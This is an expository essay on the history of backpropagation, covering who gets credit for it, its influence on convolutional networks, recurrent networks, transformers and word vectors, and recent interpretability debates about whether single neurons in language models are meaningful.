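Engineers working on optimal control used closely related calculations by the 1960s. In a 1970 master's thesis at Helsinki, Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method, in which a single backward pass through a calculation gives the effect of every earlier quantity on the result. Linnainmaa wanted to track rounding errors and did not apply the method to neural networks.

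Paul Werbos did connect the method to neural networks. As a doctoral student at Harvard, he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, but Minsky was not interested. Minsky confirmed the meeting to Olazaran and said he had thought the method impractical because it converged slowly and would get stuck in local minima. In 1972 Werbos wrote a 20-page paper on training a multilayer perceptron this way. By his account, a Harvard scientist agreed it would work but thought it was not substantial enough for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis therefore applied the method to forecasting in political science, with only a few remarks on neural networks. He returned to neural networks in a paper he presented in 1981.

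Chapter 8 credits David Parker with independently deriving a similar rule and Yann LeCun with studying a roughly similar one, both in 1985. It mentions neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. Werbos suspected that his idea had reached the PDP group by word of mouth, partly because an official who had turned down his proposal later helped to fund the group. Rumelhart denied this and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publication. Olazaran found no evidence that settled the matter.

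The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has long criticised Hinton and others for failing to credit Linnainmaa. His *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026) also dates successful deep learning to 1965, when Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a working method for networks with many hidden layers. That is a fair claim about depth, but their method fitted one layer at a time and did not send errors backward. Hinton replied to the criticism online in 2020, writing that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation and that the 1986 papers had missed earlier inventors because their authors did not know the history. He did claim to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations.

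The hidden codes for parity and symmetry in chapter 8 support this claim, but the *Nature* paper gives better evidence. Its network learned 100 of 104 facts about who was related to whom in two families, one English and one Italian. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not show what people had in common. The hidden units nevertheless came to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family. LeCun, who had a rival claim to the algorithm, wrote in 1988 that the concepts were new even if the algorithm was not. Linnainmaa has priority for the general algorithm and Werbos for proposing its use in neural networks, while Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave the demonstration that persuaded other people to use it.

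### Three lines of descent

Enthusiasm faded again in the 1990s, and the name "deep learning" did not catch on until the 2000s. In *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, Rogers and McClelland (2014) considered the idea that all the key ingredients of deep learning systems date from the 1980s or soon after, and that the most important additions since then may be very large training sets and very powerful computers. McClelland co-authored the 1986 volumes and so had an interest in this idea, but it can be tested against particular cases.

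The clearest influence came from the network in chapter 8 that distinguished a T from a C. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from US postal codes, and they credited that chapter with the technique of making many connections share one weight. With sharing, about 64,000 connections needed fewer than 10,000 adjustable weights. The network was trained on 7,291 digits and misread 5 percent of the test set. Fukushima had already built a network with repeated feature detectors in 1980, so LeCun chiefly took from the 1986 volumes a way to train such detectors by backpropagation.

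Scaling this up took more than two decades. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network of the same family, with 60 million weights, on 1.2 million photographs. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors. They replaced the S-shaped activation function with one that passes positive inputs on unchanged. Its slope is 1 for those inputs, so it does not shrink error signals as the logistic function does. The network won a major image recognition contest with an error rate of 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up, vindicating the bet on large networks that DARPA had made in 1988.

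The second line begins with the recurrent networks of chapter 8. Jeffrey Elman, who had co-written a chapter on speech perception for the second volume, trained a network in 1990 to predict the next word in 10,000 short sentences built from 29 words. After each word, the program copied the activity of the hidden units into context units, which fed into the hidden layer together with the next word. The codes for the words were arbitrary, but the network's hidden patterns came to separate nouns from verbs and living things from objects, because such groupings help with prediction. Rogers and McClelland recount that Elman's later networks learned to match the verb "likes" to "man" in "The man who owns dogs who chase cats likes ice-cream", despite the two plural nouns between them.

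Today's language models still learn mainly by predicting the next word, as Elman's network did, but they no longer use recurrence. In recurrent networks, error signals fade as they pass back through many time steps. Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reduced this problem in 1997 with units that can hold a value over long stretches. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation network. For each word it produces, such a network calculates how relevant each input word is and combines the input words' codes in those proportions. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which keeps attention but has no recurrence. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which made it practical to train on trillions of words. Speech engineers were already predicting words from counts of word sequences, so Elman was not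 the only source of the prediction task.

The volumes also promoted distributed representations, which code each item as a pattern over many units, each of which helps to code many items. These led to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. In 2003, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to learn a vector for each word while predicting the next word, and they credited the idea to Hinton's work of 1986. Five passes through 14 million words of news took three weeks on 40 processors. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google sped up training by removing the hidden layer, which let them learn from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Subtracting their vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Each word still had only one vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant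 the side of a river or a business that lends money. Attention solved this problem by adjusting each word's vector to its context.

Rogers and McClelland's conclusion therefore fits work on images better than work on language. LeCun's design mostly needed data, computing power and a better activation function, but attention was a new mechanism that replaced part of what the 1986 volumes offered.

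### Whether single units are meaningful

The PDP group expected concepts to correspond to patterns over many units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Smolensky's 1986 work for the point that concepts need not line up with single units. Many researchers who study the insides of language models accepted this point and stopped looking at individual hidden units, which they call neurons. They instead trained sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-describe the activity as a small number of more readable features. Arora and colleagues found that the neurons give just as sparse a description.

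A well-known neuron in an older image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they have too few neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire instead blames that network's design and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99 percent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis.

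A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize in a few words. Its main test of sparsity kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. That test used a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated it on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation of a single prediction can therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is readable.

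*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic (2026), examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron pushed the model towards the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. To make the model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact.

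These findings count against the view that a single unit means nothing by itself, but they are consistent with distributed representation. The model still spreads each fact over many units, and the "John" unit contributes to many facts. Similarly, the 1986 family network had hidden units that stood for nationality or generation and helped encode every person.

### Whether a brain could learn this way

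Grossberg objected in 1987 that the backward pass reuses the forward weights, so a brain would need a second pathway with an exact copy of each weight, and he saw no plausible way for the copies to get there. Rogers and McClelland reply that critics take the algorithm too literally. For them, the important point is that learning reduces some measure of error, and they argue that a network can get the necessary information from differences in its own activity at successive moments. They add that the network doesn't need a teacher, since the next event can serve as the target, as it did for Elman's network. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues weakened Grossberg's objection in 2016 by showing that small networks can learn even when fixed random weights carry the errors back. In later tests, this method worked poorly on large image tasks.

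*How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) describes a stricter test proposed by Qianli Liao, Liu Ziyin, Yulu Gan and their colleagues at MIT. They argue that a brain has no outside designer, so a plausible model has to organise its own learning machinery as well as its connections. They showed that randomly connected units following simple local instructions can turn themselves into a network that learns from data. This makes it easier to believe that evolution could have arrived at something as effective as backpropagation. However, the result is about artificial networks, and experiments on brains are needed to find out whether neurons follow such rules.

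### Continuity of method and change of aim

In Stanford Report's *The cognitive research behind AI's rise* (2024), McClelland calls backpropagation the basis of all later deep learning systems and of nearly all the AI that drives the technology industry. The occasion was a Golden Goose Award for his work with Rumelhart and Hinton. The award honours publicly funded research with unexpected benefits. McClelland also says he never thought about building an AI.

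In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) argue that connectionism changed around 2010. They are writing about scientists who use networks to model minds and brains, not about engineers. They say that classical connectionists built models to find out what their theories implied, and they quote McClelland's warning that a good fit never shows that a model is the true explanation. Modern connectionists, they say, often treat prediction as the goal, and they quote one who equates understanding a phenomenon with predicting all the explainable variation in the data.

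The two accounts are compatible, because McClelland describes what happened to a method and Guest and Martin describe what scientists want from it. The break is less sharp than the date suggests. In 2014, Rogers and McClelland were still defending models as a way to explore ideas. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) review research that uses language models to predict brain activity in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, and they also do not equate prediction with explanation. They take successful prediction as evidence that a model captures something relevant to human language, but ask for behavioural, causal and biological evidence before concluding that the brain works the same way.
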